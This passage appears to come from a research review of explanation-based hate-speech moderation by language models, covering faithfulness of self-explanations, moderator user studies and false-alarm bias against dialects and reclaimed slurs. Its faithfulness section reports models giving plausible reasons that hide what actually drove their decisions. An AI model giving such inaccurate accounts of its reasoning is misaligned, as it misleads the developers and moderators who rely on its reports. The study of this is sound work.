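OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons from a written policy, but the developer can replace it. The BiasGuard results come from a single set of rules, so they don't show how well a model would follow a different one. That matters because Meta's policy, for example, probably allows the hiring sentence despite its implication.

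### Do the explanations cause the gains?

In these experiments, some kinds of explanation, used in training or added to the input, usually made classifiers somewhat more accurate. The reason is less clear. A HARE model learns from several paragraphs that GPT-3.5 wrote about each post, so it may benefit from the larger model's knowledge or simply from having more training text. A useful control would be to train the same model on fluent explanations written for other posts. If accuracy still rose, the reasoning in the explanations would not be the cause.

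The annotators' statements name the group and the stereotype, as proposed, but they barely changed the results, which also counts against the simplest version of the idea. Connecting the stereotype to the wording of the post seems to matter more than naming it.

Asking a model to reason while it classifies a post can reduce its accuracy. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain step by step, its accuracy on Social Bias Frames fell from 80% to 73%. The published figures imply that it caught more offensive posts but also wrongly flagged an additional 12% of all posts.

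### Finding a bias that isn't there

A prompt such as "What stereotype does this post convey?" assumes that the post conveys one. A model can answer it fluently for almost any sentence that mentions a group, because familiar stereotypes appear many times in its training data. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as over-interpreting harmless statements. Given a description of a professor telling a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!", with no mention of anyone's race, GPT-3.5 wrote that the remark implied people of colour are not usually articulate.

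Training data can also build in the assumption that every post implies a bias. The generator from *Latent Hatred* was trained only on hateful tweets, so it had no examples where the right answer was "nothing". It would presumably produce a stereotype even for a friendly tweet about Muslims. The Social Bias Frames model can at least leave the targeted group and implied statement blank.

Giving a model written rules reduces wrongful flagging but can make it miss more harmful texts. In the BiasGuard tests, GPT-4o without rules flagged harmless texts that made up about 40% of the Social Bias Frames sample. With rules, this fell to 6%, while misses rose from about 2% of the sample to 14%. An operator that worries about wrongful flagging would probably accept that trade-off.

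Another remedy is to make the explanation more precise. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), which reports no experiments, proposes separating the content of an implication from people's attitudes to it. The content might be a negative quality, such as women being less qualified. The attitudes include whether the writer believes it, wants it to be true or intends to make it true, and whether a typical person or an expert would believe it. For the manager, the explanation would record that the speaker believes women are less qualified. For the engineer, it would record the same content but not the belief.

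The scheme also gives clearer boundaries between the categories in *Latent Hatred*. The writer of a threat intends to bring about some harm to the target, while the writer of incitement, as the scheme defines it, may only want the harm to happen. When a model confuses the two, a moderator could see which condition it got wrong.

Schouten and colleagues anticipate the objection that the full scheme is too complicated for ordinary annotation. They suggest that annotators keep using simple categories and answer a follow-up question, such as whether the writer really intends to harm someone. A harder problem is that they criticise definitions based on a writer's motives, which a classifier can't observe, but also ask what the writer believes. They address this by saying that only the belief suggested by the message and its context matters, but moderation software often lacks that context.

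### Are these the model's actual reasons?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation **plausible** if people find it convincing and **faithful** if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. The annotators who accepted CHARM's explanations judged plausibility, and so did GPT-4 when it graded HARE's. Neither test examined how the models reached their verdicts.

The Social Bias Frames and HARE models write the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict, though it may reflect some of the same internal processing. BiasGuard writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning is not verifiable.

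One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the part of the input it gives as the reason. Suppose a model flags the hiring sentence and gives the stereotype about women as its reason. If it flags "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more men" just as confidently, its decision probably depended on something else, perhaps the phrase "lower our standards". *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) applies this idea systematically. A second language model changes one concept in a question at a time, and a statistical model estimates how much each change affects the answer. Comparing these effects with the concepts the explanation presents as influential shows what it left out. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of social bias on the answer. A moderation model could likewise give a respectable reason for a decision that depended on an identity term.

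Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency checks. For example, a researcher can ask a model to rewrite a text so that the model's verdict would change, then submit the new version separately to see whether it does. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and they concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

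*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) repeats the objection that passing a check of this kind shows only that a model's outputs agree with one another. It also warns against another common test, in which researchers feed the explanation back in to see whether it leads to the same verdict. A toxicity explanation can give several valid reasons that relate to the text in complicated ways. It may also state the prejudice openly, so the model could react to the explanation and ignore the post, as it could with the added premises in SoftHateBench.

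More recent results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by measuring whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour, and finds that it generally does. About 7% of explanations from leading models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for two small models. In one misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between the deaths of four men and four women. It let the men die and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but that principle did not predict its behaviour. Explanations were least faithful on moral dilemmas of this kind and most faithful on a diabetes dataset. Judging an implied insult seems closer to the dilemmas, so the average result may overstate how faithful explanations are in moderation.

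Unfaithful explanations are a bigger problem for developers than for moderators. A moderator deciding about one post can check whether "women are less qualified" follows from the sentence and its context, even if the model flagged the post for another reason. A developer trying to find out why the model keeps flagging counter-speech needs the actual reason, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could lead them to fix the wrong problem.

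## Experiments that show explanations to human moderators

A moderator in a hurry may accept an explanation such as "women are less qualified" without checking whether the post implies it. Several research teams have tested how people use such explanations, mostly by paying crowdworkers to act as moderators.

### BiasX

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 American crowdworkers to judge the same 30 posts from the Social Bias Frames data. Ten were easy. Ten were subtly toxic, such as "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!", which implies that women can't program. Ten only looked toxic, such as a complaint about the rain that used swear words. The researchers chose the 20 harder posts from those a toxicity classifier had got wrong, picking ones that seemed difficult but had a clear answer.

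Participants chose between four actions. "Allow" was for harmless posts and "Lenient" for aggressive or foul-mouthed ones without prejudice. "Moderate" was for prejudice and stereotypes, and "Block" for hate speech or encouragement of violence. Each participant worked under one of four conditions, chosen at random:

- no explanation
- only the name of the targeted group
- an explanation from GPT-3.5, which named the group and the implied stereotype (the Social Bias Frames format) or said why the post was harmless
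- an explanation of the same kind by two of the researchers, who acted as the experts

The table gives the percentage of posts for which participants chose exactly the right action, and the median time they took.

| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Only look toxic | Easy | All 30 posts | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 | 10.6 |
| Group name only | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 | 14.6 |
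| GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 15.0 |
| Expert | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on those that only looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, the gain reported in the abstract, but lowered it by 2.1 points on the posts that only looked toxic. Over all 30 posts, they made no difference. Each figure for a set of ten posts is based on roughly 1,100 judgments, so chance could easily produce differences of about two points.

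A single post can also make a large difference in a set of ten. The writer of one subtly toxic post says that someone is "biologically" still a man without his makeup and clothes. Without an explanation, 39.7% of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 60.2% when they were given GPT-3.5's explanation that it insults transgender people. If these percentages use the same scoring as the table, that one post accounts for about 2 of the 2.4 points.

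### When the explanation is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 56.4% for the same subtly toxic posts and GPT-3.5 explanations, compared with 46.5% in the table. The higher figure comes from looser scoring that combines Allow with Lenient and Moderate with Block, so participants only had to judge correctly whether a post was toxic. With expert explanations, the looser score was 64.1%. The paper doesn't report this score for people who saw no explanation, so we can't tell from the 56.4% whether the GPT-3.5 explanations helped or hurt.

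GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts, compared with nine of the ten that only looked toxic and all the easy ones. Its wrong explanations could mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly. One post jokes that in Alabama the dating site eHarmony and the family-history site Ancestry are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 missed this implication and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Correct answers fell from 55.4% without an explanation to 39.8% with this one. However, a moderator applying Meta's policy would probably allow the post, because people from Alabama are not a protected group.

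Participants did not always follow the explanations. An expert explanation names a group and a stereotype only when the researchers consider the post toxic, so anyone who followed it blindly would have got nearly every post right on the looser scoring. Participants still put 36% of the subtly toxic posts on the non-toxic side. Some may not have read the explanation, while others may have understood the implication and seen nothing wrong with it.

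Participants were poor judges of how much the explanations helped them. About 77% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who saw expert explanations. However, only the expert explanations clearly improved participants' decisions.

BiasX also leaves out an important kind of false alarm, the polite remark that is harmless in context, such as the hiring sentence when the female engineer says it. Its posts that only looked toxic are mostly swearing and shouting, and few mention a social group. GPT-3.5 was unlikely to generate an implied stereotype for a complaint about rain, for example. Polite remarks would be a harder test, because a fluent explanation that the engineer's comment implies women are less qualified might persuade moderators to remove it.

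### Slower decisions and political differences

All three kinds of explanation added 4 to 5 seconds per post, an increase of about 40%. At that pace, a team could review nearly 30% fewer posts in a day. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra time partly justified, because they want moderators to think more carefully instead of relying on shortcuts such as the presence of swear words.

Participants who saw only the group name seem to have thought more, since one or two words take almost no time to read. But the extra time didn't improve their decisions. In that condition, 56% of participants called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. With only the label "women" next to the hiring sentence, a moderator still has to work out what the sentence implies about women. The label could also be wrong, since it came from the model.

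Accuracy varied more with participants' political views than with the explanations they saw. Strongly liberal participants chose the right action for 53.5% of the subtly toxic posts, and strongly conservative participants did so for 39.5%, a gap about twice as large as the gain from expert explanations. Over all 30 posts, the figures were 67.3% and 54.9%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with rules and answers that the researchers wrote. A conservative participant who saw no prejudice in the remark about the boyfriend would be marked wrong, even if many Americans agreed with them. The gap was nearly as large on the easy posts (87.7% and 74.3%), so a difference in noticing subtle bias can't fully explain it. Participants may also have disagreed about when a prejudiced post deserves Block instead of Moderate. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether explanations could narrow the gap.

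### Professional moderators

Professional moderators know their platform's policy far better than crowdworkers who have just read a page of instructions. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations made 25 experienced Snapchat moderators faster. Each moderator judged 800 posts in each of three settings, and the order of the settings varied.

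In one setting, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw a **generic explanation**, the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a **structured explanation**, which highlighted parts of the post and labelled each part's role. For "immigrants are parasites", a generic explanation would give the rule against dehumanising comparisons. A structured one would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

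Without explanations, the moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations cut this by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Generic explanations made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds). Of the moderators, 60% used the structured explanations consistently. Most looked at the generic ones only when in doubt, and 12% ignored them completely.

The average effect did not hold for every moderator. Structured explanations made 36% of the moderators significantly faster and 12% slower, with no clear change for the rest. All the moderators who slowed down had started with the structured setting, so they may just have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

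Calabrese and colleagues took explanations from an existing dataset and added errors, rather than using a real model's explanations, because the best available model scored an F1 of only about 0.53. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless but presented as violations, and another 10% were hateful with a wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on those posts. Overall accuracy is a weak test here, since 90% of the posts broke the rules and a moderator who rejected everything would have scored about 90%. The separate result for harmless posts is better evidence that wrong explanations did not mislead these moderators much.

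That is reassuring, but it may not apply to implied bias. A structured explanation highlights words in the post. In the hiring sentence, it could mark "women" as the target, but there are no words to highlight for the implied claim that they are less qualified. The moderators reported that they sometimes had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted parts. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested free-text explanations of subtle posts with professional moderators.

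The two studies' results on time are easier to reconcile, because highlighting helps moderators navigate text they have to read anyway, while a free-text explanation adds more text for them to read and judge.

### Persuasive explanations for the wrong verdict

**Over-reliance** means following a machine's advice even when it is wrong. To test how far explanations alone could influence people, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. They then had 2,400 Americans rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Each person saw a tweet with no explanation, one, or both.

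One tweet said, roughly, that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. GPT-3 generated an argument that the tweet was hateful because it downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology. The explanation is fluent and describes a real harm, but it almost reverses the tweet's meaning.

The table shows how much a short explanation changed the average rating. The labels "harmless" and "hateful" come from the dataset's original annotators.

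| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

An explanation for the wrong verdict moved ratings by 0.48 points on harmless tweets and 0.39 on hateful ones. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 reason step by step, its arguments for the wrong verdict had less effect and did not significantly change ratings for either kind of tweet. People may have found the long arguments less convincing, or may not have finished reading them.

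Wang and colleagues' main result is that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but this figure is probably too high. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three raters who saw an explanation differed from that of three raters who had not. With panels that small, some verdicts would change even without explanations, and the study had no repeat panel to measure how many. Many of the tweets were also borderline, since even the "harmless" ones had an average rating of 3.16 without explanations. The shifts in the average ratings are stronger evidence of persuasion.

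Explanations can affect moderators in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, had 283 crowdworkers judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people. Some saw the tweets with the words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, while others saw a slightly altered version that the classifier would have accepted. Participants reported less distress with highlighting than with no explanation, perhaps because they could concentrate on a few words.

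The altered tweets had worse effects. One still insulted Chinese people after the researchers removed the hashtag "#ChineseVirus", and the removal may have suggested to readers that the rest was acceptable. People who saw the altered versions became slightly more likely to agree with negative statements about China and Asian people. Asian participants in this condition also reported more distress than other participants.

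These results are tentative because Nguyen and colleagues tested many outcomes and the effects were small. One of their three "stereotype" statements was that the Chinese Communist Party spies on innocent people, which someone could believe without being prejudiced against Asians. But the study raises a reasonable concern about explanations of implied bias. A moderator who uses them would read claims like "women are less qualified" many times a day, and BiasX did not measure how that affects moderators.

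### Arguments on both sides

Showing people arguments for both verdicts might reduce over-reliance. In the GPT-3 experiment, average ratings hardly changed when people saw both. But the longer pairs of arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll far enough to read everything.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), reports a larger difference. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose which part of German criminal law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. For each person with AI help, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

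| What the assistant showed | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the assistant was wrong and gave a single suggestion, people chose the wrong law more than half the time. Showing them arguments on both sides raised their accuracy in those cases by 28 points, even though the researchers had made the arguments for the wrong law look stronger. It also took about 16% more time and may have slightly reduced accuracy when the assistant was right.

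Which design is better depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is p, average accuracy is 86.7p + 46.0(1 − p) with a single suggestion and 82.0p + 74.0(1 − p) with arguments on both sides. The break-even point is about p = 0.86. If the assistant were right only 60% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on BiasX's subtly toxic posts, accuracy would be much higher with arguments on both sides. The break-even point would differ for implied bias, because these participants were choosing between laws rather than interpreting an implied meaning.

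Another approach is to tell people what they are likely to miss. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a small language model to name signs of toxicity that one group of annotators tended to overlook. They then asked 232 people to judge conversations between users and chatbots, with that group's verdict shown to everyone. Participants agreed with the majority of all annotators 60.9% of the time when they also saw the signs the model named, compared with 49.8% when they didn't. A prediction from a second model, without reasons, didn't help (48.2%), although it contained more useful information than the signs did.

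So people can also give a machine's judgment too little weight, and reasons may help when a score alone does not. But an accuracy of 49.8% is no better than guessing, so the conversations must have been very hard or the group's verdict misleading. Cues might add less to decisions that people already make fairly well.

Help from a model can also distort later tests of that model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in conversations about community life, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not save time, but people felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels as the correct answers, the model appeared more accurate than when they used labels from people working alone. A platform that checks a model against its best reviewers' labels would get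 the same inflated result if those reviewers had seen the model's suggestions.

### Explanations from newer models

GPT-3.5 explained six of the ten posts correctly, but that result is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on eight of the same posts, though they did not show its explanations to participants. None of the later user studies repeats BiasX with a stronger model.

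Researchers have asked people to rate newer explanations instead. In *HateMirage* (2026), two annotators rated GPT-4's explanations of 100 examples of subtle abuse on a scale of 1 to 5. Most scores for identifying the target were between 4 and 5, and scores for the writer's intent were close to 4. Explanations of what the text implied, which a moderator would need for the hiring sentence, scored only 3 to 4.

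In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations from systems based on Claude and Llama. English and French explanations averaged around 4 or higher, while Greek ones scored lower. Annotators also said that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. *HateXScore* (2026) compares models on automatic measures of explanation quality and finds the clearest differences between model families on implicit hate. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that explains slurs well will also explain implicit hate well.

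An explanation that people rate highly doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In the GPT-3 experiment, people rated short explanations for labelling a harmless tweet hateful as more persuasive (3.37) than explanations for labelling it harmless (3.03). A platform that chose its explanations by such ratings could select ones that encourage wrongful removals.

Showing explanations only for hard posts can limit both the extra time and the errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, favours automating the easy cases and giving human experts detailed reasons for the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also suggest explaining only the hard posts. But these posts are difficult to recognise, because a classifier that confidently passes the hiring sentence will treat it as an easy case.

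Better models should make fewer obvious mistakes like the one about the two websites, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. In the experiment on German law, wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were close to the right answer and the least when they were irrelevant. An explanation that the female engineer thinks women are less qualified would also be wrong but close to right, because the stereotype exists and fits her words. A moderator could reject it only by knowing what her boss had just offered.

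## Who bears missed harm and who bears wrongful flagging

If a newspaper removes the hiring sentence when the female engineer posts it, it silences a woman who thinks women can pass the test. Leaving the sentence up when the manager posts it also harms women, because the comment then insults them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) make a similar point about race in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Minorities are the usual victims of abuse, and they are harmed both when software mistakes their speech for abuse and when it misses abuse against them, which lets the abusers continue.

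Catching more implied bias tends to increase wrongful flagging. Openly abusive posts contain slurs and insults that are rare in harmless ones. Implied insults contain weaker clues, such as the name of a group or a sensitive topic, which also appear when members of the group describe their lives, report discrimination or answer an insult. A model that gives these clues more weight to catch implied bias will also flag more harmless posts by and about the people it should protect.

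Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flagging and missed harm both come from judging a message by its wording instead of by what it does. They acknowledge that most evidence for the two errors comes from different populations, so their claim that the same communities suffer both is an inference. Arabic is one fairly clear case of this overlap in their own tests. The guard model PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless Arabic texts that resemble hate, its highest rate in any of eleven languages. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, a higher rate than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin letters.

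### An example with 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 carry implied hate and 99,000 are harmless. The table applies the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured on ToxiGen for two commercial services.

| | Amazon's rates (51.9% missed, 7.2% false alarms) | Perspective's rates (75.4% missed, 1.2% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 481 | 246 |
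| Hateful posts missed | 519 | 754 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 7,128 | 1,188 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 17% |

These rates only illustrate the arithmetic, because nearly all of ToxiGen's statements are about social groups, while most posts on a real platform are not.

With Amazon's rates, the platform catches 235 more hateful posts than with Perspective's, but it also wrongly flags 5,940 more harmless posts, or about 25 for each additional hateful post caught. To catch 481 hateful posts and have half of its flags be correct, the platform would need a false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

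An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which harmless posts get flagged most often. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless posts mention a minority and account for half of the 7,128 false alarms. The classifier would then flag 36% of the harmless posts that mention a minority and 4% of the others.

### Equal error rates for different groups

**Equalised odds** is a fairness standard that requires a classifier to have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate for every group. For two groups, A and B, this means

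P(flagged | harmful, A) = P(flagged | harmful, B)

P(flagged | harmless, A) = P(flagged | harmless, B)

where P(flagged | harmful, A) is the probability that the classifier flags a harmful post from group A.

A single threshold can easily fail this standard. Suppose two groups of writers each post 100 harmful and 100 harmless comments. The comments are equally harmful in both groups, but the classifier scores every comment from group B 0.2 higher because of its dialect. With invented scores, the results might be as follows.

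| Threshold | Group | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | B | 10% | 30% |
| 0.7 | A | 80% | 2% |
| 0.7 | B | 40% | 10% |

At either threshold, the classifier wrongly flags more of group B's harmless comments and misses more of group A's harmful ones. The platform could equalise the rates by using a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. But it would have to guess each writer's dialect, and many people would object to rules that depend on dialect. Separate thresholds also work only because group B's dialect raises all of its scores by the same amount. If the classifier were worse at ranking group B's comments, the platform could usually equalise both rates only by making worse decisions about group A.

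Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that the public classifier toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" at 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second.

Studies can compare a classifier's errors by grouping posts according to who wrote them or whom they are about. Studies of dialect group posts by author, while the audits of commercial services grouped them by the people discussed and found both missed harm and wrongful flagging unevenly distributed. A classifier could satisfy equalised odds under one grouping and fail it under the other.

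Accuracy figures for each group don't always alert people to wrongful flagging. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), machine learning practitioners compared models. One model correctly classified 94.2% of the toxic texts that mentioned a particular minority identity but only 59.5% of the harmless ones, so it wrongly flagged about 40% of the harmless texts. Even after seeing accuracy by group, 42% of the participants chose this model. The paper suggests also showing practitioners how far a model departs from equalised odds.

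Reporting only one kind of error can be just as misleading. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged no harmless texts in Hindi, but it also missed all the implicit hate. The list was in Devanagari script and the texts were in Latin letters, so nothing matched.

Small samples can also make a fair system look unfair. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, by chance alone. They estimate that a test needs about 200 cases per language to detect a language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect one that is 5 points worse.

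### African American English

The best-known evidence of unequal false alarms comes from two 2019 studies of African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06. Speakers of African American English understand the first sentence as harmless.

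The researchers used software to estimate whether tweets in two hate speech datasets were in African American English or in "white-aligned" English, the variety associated with white Americans. They then trained a classifier on each dataset. These are the results for the dataset whose tweets were labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither".

| Type of English | Wrongly classified as offensive | Wrongly classified as neither | Accuracy |
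|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 46.3% | 1.1% | 94.3% |
| White-aligned | 9.0% | 7.9% | 87.5% |

As in the invented example, one group had more false alarms and the other had more misses. Accuracy was higher for African American English, probably because annotators had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that a classifier could get most of them right by calling nearly everything offensive.

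Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on two other groups of tweets. The first group had 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with black Americans, and the second had 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons across categories such as hate, sexism and harassment, the classifiers flagged the first group's tweets significantly more often, at up to 2.7 times the rate. In only one comparison, for racism, was the second group flagged significantly more often, and the classifier rarely detected racism in either group.

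Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so some of the differences could reflect what people wrote. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same offensive word. The differences were usually smaller but did not disappear.

Ghimire found a similar pattern in 2025 by running toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. Toxicity scores averaged 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at nearly every threshold. However, Ghimire counted every flag as a false alarm without checking whether the tweet was harmless. Toxic-bert is also an older model, and its developers now recommend a successor, so the results are weaker evidence about the newest moderation systems.

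*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research on how the bias enters newer language models. Filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from their training text, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of documents in one major dataset. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, are about 4% less accurate on African American English. Guard models are built from language models trained in these ways, so they could inherit the bias, but measuring how often they wrongly flag dialect would be better evidence.

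### Language models and sensitive subjects

Language models also flag harmless statements in standard English when the subject is sensitive. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three models on posts from *Latent Hatred*, Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen. They removed posts with swear words and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. They tried five prompts, including one that asked the model to fill in "hateful" or "neutral" and another that asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.

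The table shows approximate error rates on *Latent Hatred* for those two prompts, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Fill in the word: missed | Fill in the word: flagged wrongly | Answer and explain: missed | Answer and explain: flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7% | 63% | 39% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 99% | 19% | 51% |

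Mixtral labeled nearly everything hateful with the first prompt, while with the second it missed more hate but wrongly flagged far fewer posts. Changing the prompt for LLaMA also mainly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Similarly, models of comparable size in Safety-Flag erred in opposite directions.

One harmless post in this test was a news headline about vandals targeting a black woman's home in Maryland. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive groups and topics trigger the false alarms. This is plausible but not firmly established, because they compared datasets without changing the group or topic in individual posts. GPT-3.5 made no false alarms on ToxiGen with any prompt, but the harmless statements there are easier to classify. One, for example, is about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. The ToxiGen rates in the example of 100,000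 posts may therefore be too low for news reports and arguments about prejudice.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms by newer models in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4o about 78,000 comments that people had labelled harmless. Roughly half of its false alarms were on comments without offensive words. But those comments made up 84% of the set, so a harmless comment was about five times as likely to be flagged if it contained an offensive word. Correcting for offensive words would still leave many false alarms.

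To look for other factors, the researchers took short, harmless comments without offensive words and had three models generate a likely author and situation for each. They then compared the topics in these imagined scenes between wrongly flagged comments and correctly passed ones. Political subjects were much more strongly associated with false alarms than race or gender was.

The scene a model generates may be unrelated to how it classifies a comment, so Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of topics directly. They added an opening such as "In a discussion about politics" to 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral opening, this raised the false-alarm rate by 0.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for Llama. Mentioning Republicans raised it by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and mentioning Democrats raised it by at most 0.4. The topic affects classification, but far too little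 to explain most false alarms.

The weak results for race are consistent with the headline example. Most of these comments were under ten words long and gave the models very little to associate with any group, whereas the headline about a black woman's home names the group and describes an attack.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs and use them to express pride or affection among themselves. Moderation software can misjudge this use because the same words can mean opposite things depending on who is speaking. Friendly insults cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which many accounts belonging to prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

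Chance and Chang tested how moderation systems handle such words, using 300 posts from the IYKYK collection, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed uses. The researchers compared these judgments with the output of four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective.

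Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was worst for the n-word, for which only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Labeling every use "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, after the researchers gave them extra definitions.

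The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models because the questionnaire told annotators to suppose that the writer belonged to the community, while systems such as WildGuard received only the post. Flagging the post might be correct if the writer were an outsider. WildGuard's developers also designed it for conversations with chatbots, not for social media. Even so, a platform that used it to moderate posts would remove a great deal of friendly speech, and this would most affect the people who use these words among themselves.

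Extra instructions had mixed effects. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, most of the changes to Gemma 2's answers were corrections, but most of the changes to answers from Llama 3 and another general model were new errors. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, but the probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

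Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the drop was twice as large for reclaimed posts. But raising the threshold could have produced much of the improvement, and the statement also makes real attacks more likely to pass.

### Which changes reduce both errors?

A platform can move its threshold to reduce one error, but this increases the other. Lengthening a word list has much the same effect. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into their English list, the list missed 46% of the implicit hate instead of 61%, but it flagged 70% of the harmless look-alikes instead of 53%. To reduce both errors, a system has to get better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones.

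**Debiasing** methods try to stop a classifier from relying on misleading clues. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested several on RoBERTa with 86,000 labelled tweets. One method trains the full classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the suspect clue, such as swear words. The simple model accounts for whatever the clue can predict, so the full classifier gains less from learning it. The researchers discard the simple model after training. Another method trains the classifier only on the third of the tweets that are hardest to learn, on the theory that it learns shortcuts from easy tweets.

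Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The table shows F1 and false-alarm rates in per cent, with a dash where the paper gives no result.

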